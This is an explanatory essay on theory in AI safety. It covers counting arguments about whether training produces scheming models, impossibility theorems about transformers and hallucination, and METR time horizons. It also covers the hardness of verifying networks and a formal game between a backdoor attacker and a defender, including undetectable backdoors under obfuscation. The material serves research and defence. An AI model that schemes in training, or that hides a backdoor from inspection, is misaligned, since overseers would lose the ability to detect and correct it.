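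Hubinger's example uses a version of Solomonoff induction. Belrose replied that she meant a different kind of simplicity, and would be "shocked" if the bias of neural networks had anything to do with the length of the shortest program. Hubinger agrees that Solomonoff induction is a poor model of training in many ways, and says he used it only to show what a valid count looks like. Neither measures how much of weight space schemers occupy.

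Carlsmith defends a looser argument. Suppose Bob ate out in a city with a thousand Chinese restaurants, a hundred Mexican ones and one Indian one. If we know nothing about his tastes, we should give substantial weight to the idea that he ate Chinese food. Carlsmith thinks it was likewise reasonable to take overfitting seriously before anyone had evidence about it. We have since learned that training favours some kinds of network, but we still need to know whether schemers are among them. He agrees that direct evidence about what training favours would matter much more than any count.

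Steven Byrnes, another critic, starts from a model that can already plan and deceive. Such a model could perform well in training with almost any goal, because behaving well is the best way to pursue it. He accepts that if scheming is ruled out for other reasons, counting arguments are negligible evidence. Much of his disagreement with Belrose and Pope is therefore about whether to assume that the model can already scheme.

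*Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) compares the dispute to Bertrand's paradox, which concerns an equilateral triangle inscribed in a circle and a random chord of that circle. The probability that the chord is longer than the triangle's side is 1/3 if we randomly choose its endpoints, 1/2 if we choose its distance from the center, and 1/4 if we choose its midpoint. The probability that a "random" AI is dangerous likewise depends on how we sample it.

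A commenter objected that friendly goals would be rare under almost any method of sampling. The post's author replied that this just counts sampling methods instead of goals. The author added that very few of the possible genomes for an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse would give it legs, yet evolution has produced many intelligent animals with legs. The author still accepts that counts provide some evidence, but gives them less weight the further they are from how training works.

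## Arguments that a theorem limits what an AI system can do

People also argue from networks that can't exist. They cite an impossibility theorem about transformers and conclude that language models will never manage some practical task. Four questions help to check such a claim:

1. Does the theorem cover one layer, one forward pass, or a whole system that writes steps and calls tools?
2. Does it guarantee failure on every input, on a typical input, or only on some input?
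3. Does it rule out approximate answers or only exact ones?
4. At what input size does it begin to apply?

### Combining two facts in one layer

Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou (2024), in *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture*, studied questions that combine two facts. The prompt lists the mothers of n people, then the professions of n people, and then asks for the profession of John's mother. If g gives each person's mother and f gives each person's profession, the model has to compute f(g(x)). The theorem is that a single attention layer can't do this reliably when

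n log₂ n > H(d + 1)p,

where H is the number of attention heads, d is the number of entries in each head's output and p is the number of bits per number.

In the proof, Faye knows f, Grace knows g, and Xavier wants to know f(g(x)). Faye and Grace can send messages to Xavier but not to each other. Grace can send g(x). Faye doesn't know g(x), so her message has to let Xavier look up any of the n professions. There are n^n possible functions f, so she needs n log₂ n bits to identify hers. With fewer bits, two different functions produce the same message, and Xavier can't tell which one Faye has.

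An attention layer has the same restriction. At the position of the word "John", each head computes a weighted average, which is one sum divided by another. The facts about professions contribute d numbers to the first sum and one to the second. Across H heads, with p bits per number, this comes to H(d + 1)p bits, which is all the information the layer receives about f.

GPT-3 has 96 heads, each with an output of 128 entries. With 16-bit numbers, the right-hand side is 96 × 129 × 16 = 198,144, and n log₂ n first exceeds this at n = 14,350, so the prompt must contain 28,700 facts. The paper uses base-two logarithms, and using natural logarithms by mistake would raise the threshold for n to about 20,007. The theorem's statement labels d as the "embedding dimension", but in the paper's definitions and proof d is the size of one head's output. Using GPT-3's full vector width of 12,288 instead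 would raise the threshold to about 950,000.

Beyond the starting point, the theorem guarantees only that the layer gets some answers wrong. If the layer falls short by R bits, its error rate over random functions and questions is at least R/(3n log₂ n). This lower bound is about 0.002% at n = 14,350 and 10% at n = 20,000, and it never exceeds one third.

The theorem also covers only one layer, and GPT-3 has 96. If each fact sits at a single position, two layers are enough, because the first can fetch the name of John's mother and the second can fetch her profession. Ordinary sentences need extra processing to gather each fact in one place. *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* extends the argument to longer compositions and more layers, but for two layers with these heads, its bound applies only to prompts of at least about 2^4,502 tokens.

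Writing out intermediate steps also helps, because once the model has written "John's mother is Helen", it only has to look up Helen. Peng and colleagues prove that a single layer needs on the order of √(n/(Hdp)) written steps to apply a function many times. The constant in their proof is 1/100, so for the layer above, this bound exceeds one step only when n is more than about two billion.

The paper also lists short questions that GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Bard got wrong in early 2024. In one, Alice is Bob's younger sister, Bob is Tim's elder brother, and the model has to say whether Alice is younger than Tim. All three models answered yes, although the two facts don't determine the answer. The theorem can't explain this mistake, because the question involves only two facts and the models had many layers and were free to reason step by step. Peng and colleagues call the examples anecdotal and acknowledge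 that their bound breaks down for multiple layers. A reader who sees both the theorem and the examples could still easily conclude that the limit it proves caused the mistakes.

### The cost of one token

In *Hallucination Stations*, Sikka and Sikka (2025) make the much broader argument that a language model can't correctly carry out a task that needs more operations than the model performs, or check another model's work on such a task. They take a model to perform about N²·d operations on N tokens, where d is the number of entries per vector, whatever the prompt asks. For example, they found that Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct performs 109,243,372,873 operations on any prompt of 17 tokens. Most of these come from multiplying by the model's weights, since N²·d is only about 890,000 here.

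"Hallucination Stations" concludes that a language model, or an agent built on one, "will unavoidably hallucinate" when a prompt contains a task of cubic complexity or higher. Its proof cites the time hierarchy theorem, which guarantees that for any given time limit, some problems take longer to solve.

The fixed budget applies to each token, so total computation grows with the number of tokens the model generates. Merrill and Sabharwal proved that a transformer can carry out t steps of a Turing machine by writing t tokens. A task that takes n³ steps therefore needs about a million tokens when n = 100, which is a lot of computation but possible.

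Sikka and Sikka anticipate this objection and give two reasons why they don't believe reasoning models avoid the limit, though they leave a rigorous analysis for later. Their first reason is that each step of a reasoning model has the same limit on computation, and a single step may need more than that. But an algorithm divides a task into steps that each take very little computation, such as reading and changing one cell of a tape. The model can follow those steps instead of attempting a large part of the task at once.

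Their second reason is that models have far fewer reasoning tokens than many tasks need. They cite work by Apple researchers on the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, which takes 1,048,575 moves with 20 discs. Any system that lists the moves, including an ordinary computer program, has to produce that much output. This is a real limit, but it comes from the token budget, which developers can raise.

Some of the paper's examples fail even under its own formula. It claims that models can't multiply large matrices because the usual method takes n³ multiplications. But two n × n matrices contain 2n² numbers, so N is at least 2n² and N² is at least 4n⁴, which is more than n³. The paper also claims that a model can't give the number of possible strings of length k, because listing them takes exponential time. With two possible tokens, the answer is 2^k, which can be calculated without listing the strings.

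The paper's definition of hallucination also includes correct answers that a model reaches without properly carrying out the task, so a proof that hallucination in this sense is unavoidable doesn't imply that the answers are wrong.

### Every computable model is wrong about something

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, give a proof that doesn't depend on the transformer at all. They count as a language model any program that always halts and turns an input string into an output string. A model hallucinates if its output differs from that of a target function f on at least one input. The proof uses diagonalization, a method that Georg Cantor introduced to compare the sizes of infinite sets:

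1. List the models as h₀, h₁, h₂ and so on, counting each stage of training as a separate model. An algorithm can produce such a list for all models that run in polynomial time.
2. List all possible prompts as s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on.
3. Choose f(s₀) to differ from h₀'s answer to s₀, f(s₁) to differ from h₁'s answer to s₁, and so on down the list.
4. Every model on the list is then wrong about at least one prompt.

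If h₀ answers "yes" to s₀, h₁ answers "no" to s₁ and h₂ answers "yes" to s₂, then f gives "no", "yes" and "no". If f(sᵢ) instead differs from the answers of all models from h₀ to hᵢ, then each model hₖ is wrong on sₖ and on every later prompt. The list can also be the training stages of a single model. So for every computable model, there is a computable target on which it makes infinitely many mistakes.

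The proof builds the target from the models' answers, so the target need not resemble any question people ask. Since the target is computable, some program gets every answer right, and that program is also a language model by the paper's definition. The theorem therefore gives a different target for each model or list of models, rather than a single computable task that every model fails. It also applies to any other program that always halts, such as a calculator.

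A model can be wrong on infinitely many prompts and still rarely make a mistake. Suppose half of all prompts are one character long, a quarter are two, an eighth are three, and so on. A model that is wrong on every prompt longer than 20 characters fails on infinitely many prompts, but on only about one in a million of those it receives.

Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) prove in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* that, with enough good training data and a suitable training method, the probability of hallucination can be made as close to zero as we like. This holds even for a target on which every model fails infinitely often. They conclude that when hallucinations are a problem in practice, the data or the algorithm is the cause.

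But their theorem doesn't predict a low error rate for real models. It assumes nothing about how the answer to one question relates to the answer to another, so the training data must in effect cover nearly every likely prompt. There are about 2 × 10^28 strings of 20 lowercase letters alone. Neither theorem can replace measuring how often a model is wrong on the questions it receives.

Xu and colleagues infer that language models without external aids "cannot be used automatically in any safety-critical decision-making". This doesn't follow from the theorem. The same proof applies to the software that controls an aircraft's engines, but that software only has to be right about engines. The good reasons not to let a language model make such decisions unsupervised come from its record of errors.

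### What tools change

A tool moves part of the computation outside the network, so a limit on the network may no longer limit the system.

| Claim | If the model writes steps | If it can also run programs |
|---|---|---|
| One layer can't combine two facts from a very long list (Peng and colleagues) | Doesn't apply, because the model can write down the first fact | Doesn't apply |
| Some tasks need more operations than one token allows (Sikka and Sikka) | Matters only if the model runs out of tokens | Matters only if no available program is fast enough |
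| Every computable model is wrong about some target (Xu and colleagues) | Still applies | Still applies, unless a tool supplies information about the target |

One of Sikka and Sikka's examples is checking that a route through 20 cities is the shortest possible. They consider comparing it with each of the about 10^17 other routes. But the Held–Karp algorithm, published in 1962, finds the shortest route in about 400 million steps, which takes a computer seconds. A model with access to a computer only has to write the program or call an existing one. It may choose the wrong tool or make a mistake in the program, but the theorem doesn't cover those errors.

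Sikka and Sikka accept that several models working together can do more than a single model can. That is hard to reconcile with a theorem that applies to agents, since an agent can run the same model many times and combine the results.

Xu and colleagues state that their theorem doesn't apply when a model receives information about the target from a source other than training examples, such as a database. The theorem still applies if the model is given only a calculator or code interpreter, because the model and the tool together form a computable system, and the same proof produces a target on which that system fails.

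### Why the TC0 limit offers little reassurance

The theorem that places a forward pass inside TC0 does not show that a single pass can't be dangerous. TC0 includes sorting, integer multiplication and division, and matrix multiplication. Multiplying two 1,000-digit numbers is well within TC0, though few people could do it in their heads. Nobody has shown that finding a flaw in a program or composing a persuasive lie is outside TC0, and such a proof would need exact definitions that these tasks don't have.

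Low test scores don't show that a model has reached a theoretical limit. Yuan and colleagues say that GPT-5.2 Pro's score of 29.2% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of advanced mathematics problems, reflects the intrinsic difficulty of discrete reasoning. But no theorem shows that a transformer that writes out its reasoning can't solve those problems, and a low score may just mean that training hasn't yet produced the necessary skill.

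Tests of agents show how much a system can do despite a limit on each pass. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimates each model's 50% time horizon. This is how long a human expert takes on tasks that an agent using the model is predicted to complete half the time. According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, METR runs each model about eight times on each task, using software that lets it act as an agent, and fits a curve relating success to the logarithm of the human time. In May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, the longest horizon the tasks could reliably measure.

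Models manage far less without a chain of thought. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* tested models this way on 43 benchmarks and found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had a 50% time horizon of roughly three minutes. The two studies used different models and tasks, so the ratio between their results is only a rough guide to how much written steps and tools contribute. The same ratio can also represent different increases in difficulty, depending on the length of the tasks. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 of the tasks and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. Extending a time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

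The 16-hour result doesn't conflict with the theorem about TC0. An agent runs a new forward pass for every token it writes, and it can run programs and read their output. METR's test allows the agent to fail half the time on a finite set of tasks, while the theorem concerns exact answers as inputs grow without limit. The hours a person needs for a task also don't measure the depth of the computation, since much of that time may go into reading, typing and looking things up.

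METR added longer and more open-ended tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published in November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models remained weaker at tasks requiring judgement than at coding. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful. Circuit complexity doesn't explain this weakness, because nobody has shown that designing a good evaluation takes more sequential computation than writing a good program.

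## What expressive power implies for checking a network

Theorems about what networks can't compute give little reassurance, so developers have to check the particular network they have built. Expressive power makes this harder. We know of no fast way to answer many questions about circuits, and because networks can imitate any circuit, the same questions are hard to answer about networks. The standard example is circuit satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether any input makes a given circuit output 1. This problem is NP-complete, and a fast method that solved it for every network would also solve it for every circuit.

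Running the network on one input is still easy, but 100 bits allow about 10^30 inputs, too many to check one by one. We can check whether a single threshold gate ever fires by setting every bit with a positive weight to 1 and the rest to 0. If the gate doesn't fire on that input, it never fires. No such shortcut is known for a network with one hidden layer.

### From a formula to a network

Take the formula

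(x OR y OR z) AND (NOT x OR y OR z) AND (NOT x OR NOT y OR NOT z).

The aim is to build a ReLU network that has a positive output for some inputs between 0 and 1 exactly when some choice of true and false values satisfies the formula. Each of the three clauses gets a unit that outputs 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true:

- x OR y OR z becomes ReLU(1 − x − y − z).
- NOT x OR y OR z becomes ReLU(x − y − z).
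- NOT x OR NOT y OR NOT z becomes ReLU(x + y + z − 2).

The network outputs 1 minus the sum of these units' outputs. On input 010, all three units output 0, so the network outputs 1. On input 100, the unit for the second clause outputs 1, so the network outputs 0.

However, the inputs can also be fractions. If x, y and z are all 1/2, every clause unit outputs 0 and the network outputs 1. The same would happen with any formula that has three variables in each clause, including formulas that nothing satisfies. To prevent this, the network also subtracts a penalty for each variable,

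p(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1),

which is the distance from x to the nearer of 0 and 1. With all three variables at 1/2, the output is now 1 − 3/2 = −1/2.

The penalties are large enough for every formula of this type. Suppose we round each variable to 0 or 1 and the rounded values make some clause false. If the rounding moved the variables by a total distance D, that clause's unit output at least 1 − D before the rounding. The penalties subtract D as well, so the network's output was at most 1 − (1 − D) − D = 0. A positive output therefore means that the rounded values satisfy the formula.

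The example needs nine hidden units, and a formula with c clauses and v variables needs c + 2v. Deciding whether such formulas are satisfiable is NP-complete, so deciding whether these networks ever have a positive output is NP-hard.

*Reluplex* (Katz et al., 2017) claimed that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) found gaps in both halves of the proof and repaired them. The proof of NP-hardness allowed fractional inputs that met the conditions without corresponding to a satisfying assignment. The proof of membership in NP relied on guessing an input and checking it, but set no limit on how many digits the input might need.

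Sälzer and Lange instead guess, for each ReLU unit, whether its weighted sum is positive or negative. With those signs fixed, the network is linear, and linear programming can find a suitable input or show that there is none. The nine-unit network has at most 2^9 = 512 combinations of signs. Search time therefore grows exponentially only in the number of ReLU units, and verification takes polynomial time if that number is bounded.

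They also proved that the problem stays NP-hard for networks with one hidden layer, one output, and only three possible values for weights and biases (a negative number, zero and a positive number). So keeping a network shallow or its weights simple doesn't make verification easy in general.

Showing that a network is unsafe can be much easier than showing that it is safe. One bad input proves a violation, and anyone can check it by running the network. But unless NP equals coNP, which most specialists doubt, some safe networks have no short proof of safety.

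### Transformers and unlimited input length

The problem is even harder for transformers because they can read texts of any length. In *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024) studied whether a given encoder accepts at least one text. They proved that no algorithm can decide this for every encoder with hard attention and suitable position vectors.

The proof uses a tiling puzzle. The text lists the tiles of a proposed solution, and the encoder accepts the text if neighbouring tiles fit together. This check takes little computing power, but no algorithm can decide in general whether a solution exists.

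Limiting precision to O(log n) bits doesn't help, even though a forward pass is then in TC0. Membership in TC0 makes it easy to check one text, while satisfiability is a question about infinitely many texts. The complexity depends on what limits the length or the precision:

| Restriction on the encoder or the text | Complexity of deciding whether it accepts any text |
|---|---|
| None | Undecidable |
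| O(log n) bits per number | Undecidable |
| At most n tokens, with n written in unary | NP-complete |
| At most n tokens, with n written in binary | NEXP-complete |
| Fixed number of bits, periodic position vectors | In NEXP |
| Fixed number of bits, any position vectors | Decidable, but NEXP-hard |

The notation for n matters because complexity theorists measure running time against the length of the question. A limit of one million tokens takes 20 digits to write in binary but a million marks in unary. With binary notation, the texts can therefore be exponentially longer than the question.

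Models in use have fixed precision and a limited context window, so the undecidability results don't apply to them. But they still have far too many possible inputs to test one by one. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^100 possible 20-token prompts. The NEXP-hardness result also rules out a polynomial-time algorithm, whether or not P equals NP.

Undecidability rules out an automatic method that always gives an answer and is never wrong. Sälzer and colleagues point out that methods that sometimes return no answer are still possible.

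### Finding the part responsible for a behaviour

Interpretability researchers often look for a circuit, which in their field means a small set of neurons that produces a behaviour. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) classifies many versions of this search for feedforward networks.

In one version, we are given a network, an input and a number u, and have to find at most u neurons that produce the same output as the full network on that input when we remove all the others. This problem is NP-complete. If the chosen neurons have to match the full network on every input, the problem is complete for Σ₂ᵖ, a class that most specialists believe is larger than NP. Even checking a proposed set is then hard, because we have to verify that two networks agree on every input.

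Another version of the problem, about redundancy, is to decide whether the output on one input stays the same when we remove any k or fewer neurons from a given set H. This is coNP-complete, meaning that a "no" has short evidence (the neurons whose removal changes the output) but a "yes" may not. If H has 20 neurons, a computer can try all of the roughly one million subsets. But if H has 4,096 neurons, there are about 4 × 10^29 ways to choose ten of them, which is too many to try.

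Adolfi and colleagues found that shallow networks don't remove the hardness, and that efficient algorithms can't even approximate the size of the smallest sufficient set, under standard assumptions. Several more modest tasks are tractable:

- **Quasi-minimal circuits.** The task is to find a set of neurons that gives the right output on one input, together with one neuron in the set whose removal changes that output.
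- **Quasi-minimal patching.** This is a similar task in which neurons keep their activations from another input instead of being removed.
- **Neurons that respond to a concept.** The task is to find neurons that are active on every input in one list and inactive on every input in another. Running the network on both lists is enough.

A quasi-minimal circuit is easy to find because we don't have to try every subset of neurons. Suppose we remove the neurons one by one, in any order. If the full network gives the right output and the empty one doesn't, the output must change from right to wrong at some step. The neurons left just before that step form a circuit that gives the right output but fails without the next neuron removed. Repeatedly halving the range finds such a step among 4,096 neurons in 12 tests. The circuit may still contain many neurons that do nothing useful.

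Adolfi and colleagues use these results to explain why the circuits that current methods find often match a model on a test set but not on other inputs. A popular automated method goes through the components one at a time and removes those whose removal has little effect. It runs in polynomial time, so it is unlikely to solve the hard versions for every network, but it is well suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits.

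This explanation is plausible, but the hardness results don't establish it. They show that if P differs from NP, an efficient method must fail on some networks, but those may not be the networks researchers have studied. A circuit may also fail on new inputs because the test set was too narrow. The theorems are more useful as a warning against inferring too much from a successful test. A set of neurons that reproduces a model's behaviour on 1,000 prompts has passed the local test, but it is a much stronger claim that it passes the global one.

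### A game between an attacker and a defender

A backdoor is a change to a model that makes it behave differently on inputs containing a secret trigger. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in 2022 that, under cryptographic assumptions, backdoors can exist that no efficient inspection of the model will detect. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, asked whether a defender can do better by waiting until an input arrives and judging whether that input is a trigger. They describe a game for a class of yes-or-no functions:

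1. The attacker chooses a function f from the class and a probability distribution over inputs.
2. Chance selects a trigger from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses another function f* from the class. It must differ from f on the trigger but on no more than a share ε of inputs overall.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with the trigger, each with probability 1/2, and has to tell which.

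The defender can read the function's full description and run it on random inputs. The attacker must choose f before seeing the trigger. Otherwise, the attacker could start from a function that already treats the trigger as an exception and insert the backdoor by removing that exception, and the defender could not tell which function was the original.

If the defender has unlimited computing time, the outcome depends on the class's Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, which is the size of the largest set of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way. Threshold gates with two inputs have VC dimension 3. They can produce all eight labellings of 00, 01 and 10, but no set of four points can be labelled in every way. For example, no threshold gate computes XOR on the four two-bit strings. In general, threshold gates with m inputs have VC dimension m + 1.

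Christiano and colleagues proved that the defender's chance of losing is proportional to the VC dimension times ε, until it reaches the 50% that guessing would give. If the function class can label d inputs in every possible way, the attacker can use only those inputs and change the label of one, which creates a backdoor affecting 1/d of them. The new function is as ordinary as the old one, so the defender can't tell that anything was changed.

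When ε is much smaller than that, the defender can use learning. The defender labels a random sample of inputs with the suspect function, learns from the sample to predict the label of the input in question, and repeats this with new samples. If most predictions disagree with the function's output, the defender rejects the input. This works because f* agrees with f on almost all inputs, so most samples contain no altered labels, and the predictions learned from them are predictions of f.

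Threshold gates with 100 inputs have a VC dimension of 101. If a backdoor affects at most one input in a million, samples of about 200,000 inputs reduce the defender's chance of losing to around 0.15%.

The best general prediction method takes exponential time. But if the class has an efficient learning algorithm, the defender can use that instead, so every efficiently learnable class is efficiently defendable against sufficiently rare changes.

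Polynomial-size circuits have VC dimension at most polynomial in n, so a defender with unlimited time would almost always catch a backdoor that affects one input in 2^n. But Christiano and colleagues proved that if one-way functions and a strong form of program obfuscation exist, an efficient defender can do little better than guess. Learning doesn't help, because the class contains pseudorandom functions, which no efficient method can learn. Reading the circuit doesn't help either, because obfuscation hides which of several equivalent programs it came from.

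Defence can also be easier than learning. A decision tree reaches its answer by checking one input bit at a time. With 1,000 leaves and uniformly random inputs, the chance of ending at a leaf 30 or more checks deep is at most about one in a million. Suppose a backdoor changes the answer on at most one input in 2^60. The trigger reaches one leaf in the original tree and one in the altered tree, and their depths must add up to at least 60, since otherwise the trees would disagree on more inputs. The original leaf is almost certainly shallower than 30, so the altered one is deeper. The defender only has to run the tree once and reject the input if it takes 30 or more checks.

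It is an open question whether circuits of logarithmic depth are efficiently defendable. These circuits can compute everything in TC0, so the impossibility theorem for general circuits doesn't settle whether networks with a fixed number of layers are efficiently defendable. The game also assumes an attacker who designs the function to defeat inspection. Ordinary training may produce networks that are hard to understand, but that difficulty isn't evidence of cryptographic obfuscation.

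### What current verifiers handle

These results all concern the worst case, and trained networks may be much easier to check. This already happens with logical formulas, where programs called SAT solvers often handle large industrial problems even though satisfiability is NP-complete.

Network verifiers benefit from a similar effect. Most calculate bounds on each unit, as interval analysis does, but usually tighter ones. If the bounds show that a ReLU unit's weighted sum is always positive or always negative in the region of interest, the verifier doesn't have to consider both cases. It splits the problem only on units where the bounds don't determine the sum's sign. A network with thousands of units may need few splits if the region is small.

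How hard a network is to verify therefore depends on its weights as well as the function it computes. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool called Relusplitter that makes a network harder to verify without changing its function, by replacing units that have a fixed sign with units that don't. The competition also includes networks built from formulas much like the one above, with up to 100 variables. The correct answers for these networks are known in advance, so they can reveal bugs in the verifiers.

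The 2026 competition had 553 networks and 3,618 problems, according to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. These are some of the networks that entrants could attempt:

| Network | Parameters | Inputs that can vary |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 |
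| Image classifiers for CIFAR-100 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 |
| Image generators with a second network that checks the image | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 |
| VGGNet16 image classifier | 138 million | About 150,000 |

The table gives the sizes of the networks in the competition, but a network's inclusion doesn't mean that any tool solved its problems. Parameter counts can also mislead, because some problems vary only a few inputs. The image generators have only five inputs that vary, and some of the VGGNet16 problems change a single pixel. The vision transformers have two or three layers, and their designers simplified them to make verification feasible. LLaMa-7B, the language model in the earlier experiments on in-context learning, has about 90,000 times as many parameters as these transformers.

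Verification of small networks has improved. *Reluplex* introduced a verifier that handled networks about ten times larger than earlier methods could. Its main test was the ACAS Xu networks, which have 300 ReLU units each. Kaulen and colleagues report that the original verification times ranged from seconds to days, and that some problems never finished. The 2025 competition allowed 116 seconds per problem.

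Rounding remains a problem even when a verifier succeeds. Many verifiers' proofs assume exact real arithmetic, but the network runs in floating point. In 2026 the organizers stopped accepting counterexamples that fell slightly outside the input limits, because even a small tolerance could make a true property count as false. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that borderline cases still depend on the software that runs the network.

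### Training a network to be easy to check

Developers can also train a network so that a simple verifier will succeed. In certified training, the loss includes bounds on the worst output within a region around each training example. Gradient descent then favours weights that give tight bounds. In the earlier interval analysis example, this loss would favour ReLU(x) over 2·ReLU(x) − ReLU(x).

This doesn't contradict the hardness theorems, which concern methods that must work for every network. The developer needs a proof for only one network and can choose one with a short proof. A single pass of interval analysis may then replace a search over exponentially many cases. An auditor who receives a finished network doesn't have that choice.

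One set of competition problems uses short time limits to test whether the training method makes verification faster. Its networks share the same architecture, with seven layers of 250 units, and are trained with ordinary training, interval bounds, or a related method that tracks sets of possible values.

The vision transformers show how modest the resulting guarantees can be. The property to verify was that changing each colour value in a given image by at most 1/255 wouldn't change the image's classification. One model, trained with a small interval-bound term in its loss, classified 62.2% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly, and the other classified 59.8% correctly. The models also differed in depth and other settings, so we can't determine the extra term's effect on accuracy from this comparison.

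A certificate for one image does not apply to the next, although certified training can make each new check take little computation. The developer also has to state the property as exact conditions on inputs and outputs. That is easy for small changes to pixels, but nobody knows how to do it for a requirement such as "the model never deceives its user".
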